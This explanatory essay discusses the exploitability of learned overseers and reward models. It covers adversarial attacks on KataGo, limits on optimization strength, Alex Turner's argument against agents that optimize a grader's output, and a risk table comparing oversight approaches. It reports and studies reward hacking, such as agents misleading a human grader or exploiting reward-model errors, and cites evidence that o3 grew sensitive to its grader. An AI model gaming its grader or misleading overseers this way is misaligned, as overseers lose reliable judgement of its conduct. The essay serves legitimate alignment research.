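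Training on known failures doesn't reliably remove the weakness behind them. The essay reports that a program starting from random play learned to beat KataGo decisively with 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, and to beat a hardened version with 6%. It also describes image classifiers that resisted the kind of small changes used in their training but remained highly vulnerable to altered images that had fooled another model. Testing them only on the familiar kind of attack would have made them look safe.

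### Limiting the search

A coding theorist can design a code on the assumption that the opponent has little computing power, but a developer has to enforce a limit on optimization, for example through a KL penalty, early stopping or a quantilizer. This sacrifices some performance. Marklund and colleagues consider the loss a serious drawback and call finding a mitigation that avoids it an important open problem.

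They also distinguish between objectives that judge outcomes and objectives that judge actions directly. Imitation learning, which trains a model to act as people do, judges actions directly. It gives the model little reason to seek out errors, because the only target is to match a set of examples. But an objective that judges outcomes, unlike imitation, can reward an agent for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. The FAR AI essay also describes imitation as one of the safer methods and says that it levels off at around human performance.

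Imitative iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that level without a strong search. A model trained to imitate people answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to copies of itself. Developers then train a new model to imitate the combined result, and repeat the process. The model does better by avoiding questions that would confuse its copies, so the optimization pressure leads away from the errors. But one misleading answer in the chain can affect all the answers that depend on it.

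### Turner's case for removing the search

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that developers should avoid building an agent that looks for errors in the first place. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he considers an objective such as how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce. An agent that cares only about this number gains as much from misleading the person as from producing diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that the person would overrate. Turner calls it unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural to make grading withstand such an agent.

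The argument applies to simple goals as well as complicated ones. Counting diamonds is much easier than judging human welfare, but a strong enough search could find errors in a grader for either. If so, the difficulty comes largely from making the grader's output the agent's goal, so a more detailed specification of what people want would not remove it.

The alternative is an agent that wants diamonds and uses its estimates to get them. The difference is like that between two hikers with altimeters that work by air pressure, one who wants to reach a high summit and one who wants a high reading. Both may climb the same mountain at first. But if they discover that a low-pressure chamber also produces a high reading, the first will treat this as a fault to allow for and the second will head for the chamber. The first hiker only needs an altimeter that is accurate enough on the way up.

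Turner does not object to using a grader in training. Developers could reward an agent for real diamonds in many situations and hope it learns to want them. They would have to correctly grade only the situations that arise in training, not every conceivable plan. Turner says it is easy to tell plausible stories about such training that don't require a robust grader.

One reply is that the search comes from the agent's own planning. Many designs for capable agents include a way of estimating how good an outcome is and a planner that looks for actions with high estimates, and this search would tend to lead the planner to the errors. Defenders of Turner's position answer that a planner works on whatever goal the agent gives it, such as finding a route or earning some money, and that "get the highest estimate" need not be one of those goals. People plan in this way, and although most have values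 that a skilled manipulator could exploit, they don't go looking for one.

The disagreement is harder to resolve if the agent's concept of its goal is slightly wrong. Suppose its concept of a diamond also covers a cheap imitation that never appeared in training. The agent could then fill warehouses with imitations without fooling itself, because they fit its concept of a diamond. Critics of Turner's view expect a capable agent that wants as many diamonds as possible to compare ways of making them and choose the cheapest. Defenders expect it to use what it learned in training and look up how people make diamonds, both of which lead to real ones. It might also discover the difference and correct its concept.

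Which outcome is more likely depends on how often the agent thinks of the imitation and how many plans it compares. If one in 10,000 of its plans uses the imitation, an agent that compares ten plans will choose such a plan at most 0.1% of the time. An agent that compares 100,000 will almost certainly have at least one such plan among its options, and will choose it if it scores highest. So Turner's proposal and a limit on search strength both rely partly on the agent seldom considering the options its values get wrong. Turner's proposal could be safer at high capability if the agent's learned habits keep those options rare even when it thinks for a long time.

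### Whether training brings the search back

The FAR AI essay also argues that a learned overseer's errors can be exploited even if the finished agent is not looking for them. Training adjusts the main system to get higher scores from the overseer, so the training process itself searches for the overseer's errors, and the system may learn to exploit them without ever having aimed to. The essay rates five approaches by how able the main system is to exploit the helper model and how much incentive it has to do so. These ratings are the writers' own judgement.

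| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Overseers that use AI to help people judge, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
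| Tools for testing or inspecting a system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The case depends on helpers being easy to fool, and Go is the essay's main evidence that greater capability doesn't solve this. The team chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since they are built to resist an opponent. Their attacker used less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo and still won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Looking further ahead helped KataGo only against some attacks. Examining 32 positions per move was enough to defeat an early attacker, but a later one won 76% of its games even when KataGo examined 10 million, although 2,048 already made it strongly superhuman.

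Playing Go is very different from judging an AI system's conduct, and the essay acknowledges that most work on fooling machine-learning systems concerns settings unlike those that matter for alignment. Overseers may also need only limited robustness. In one of the essay's examples, a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for crashing, and, when stickers on road signs confuse it, 3 points for circling the block. Someone could exploit this error, but the passengers would only be late. An overseer with many small errors could be good enough if it never rewarded a disaster.

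In 2023 the essay gave a 20% chance that developers would make AI systems robust in this limited sense before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. The history of ciphers gives one reason for hope. Codebreakers defeated most ciphers for centuries, but a standard adopted in 2001 still appears secure. Reward models had not improved in a similar way by 2026, as Zhang and colleagues showed with nonsense that received high scores.

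Turner's proposal faces a related problem, because developers choose a training method but can't directly choose what the agent will want. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 grew more sensitive to its grader's preferences during a training run, so ordinary reinforcement learning seems able to produce an agent that aims at its grader without anyone designing it to. Other ways of training with a grader may not have the same effect.

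Experiments could help settle several of the factual disagreements, such as how many options a capable agent really compares, whether reinforcement learning usually makes agents aim at their scores, whether one correction fixes many errors or only one, and how many errors separately trained reward models share. The answers may change as systems become more capable, so results from today's models can't settle these questions for good.

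Other disagreements are about design. Developers can decide whether a helper supplies the training signal or only checks the result, whether the main system may query it, how often people update it, and how much performance to give up for a weaker search. Someone who expects strong searches and shared errors has reason to keep at least one kind of check out of training, even if training on it would make the system look better on that check.
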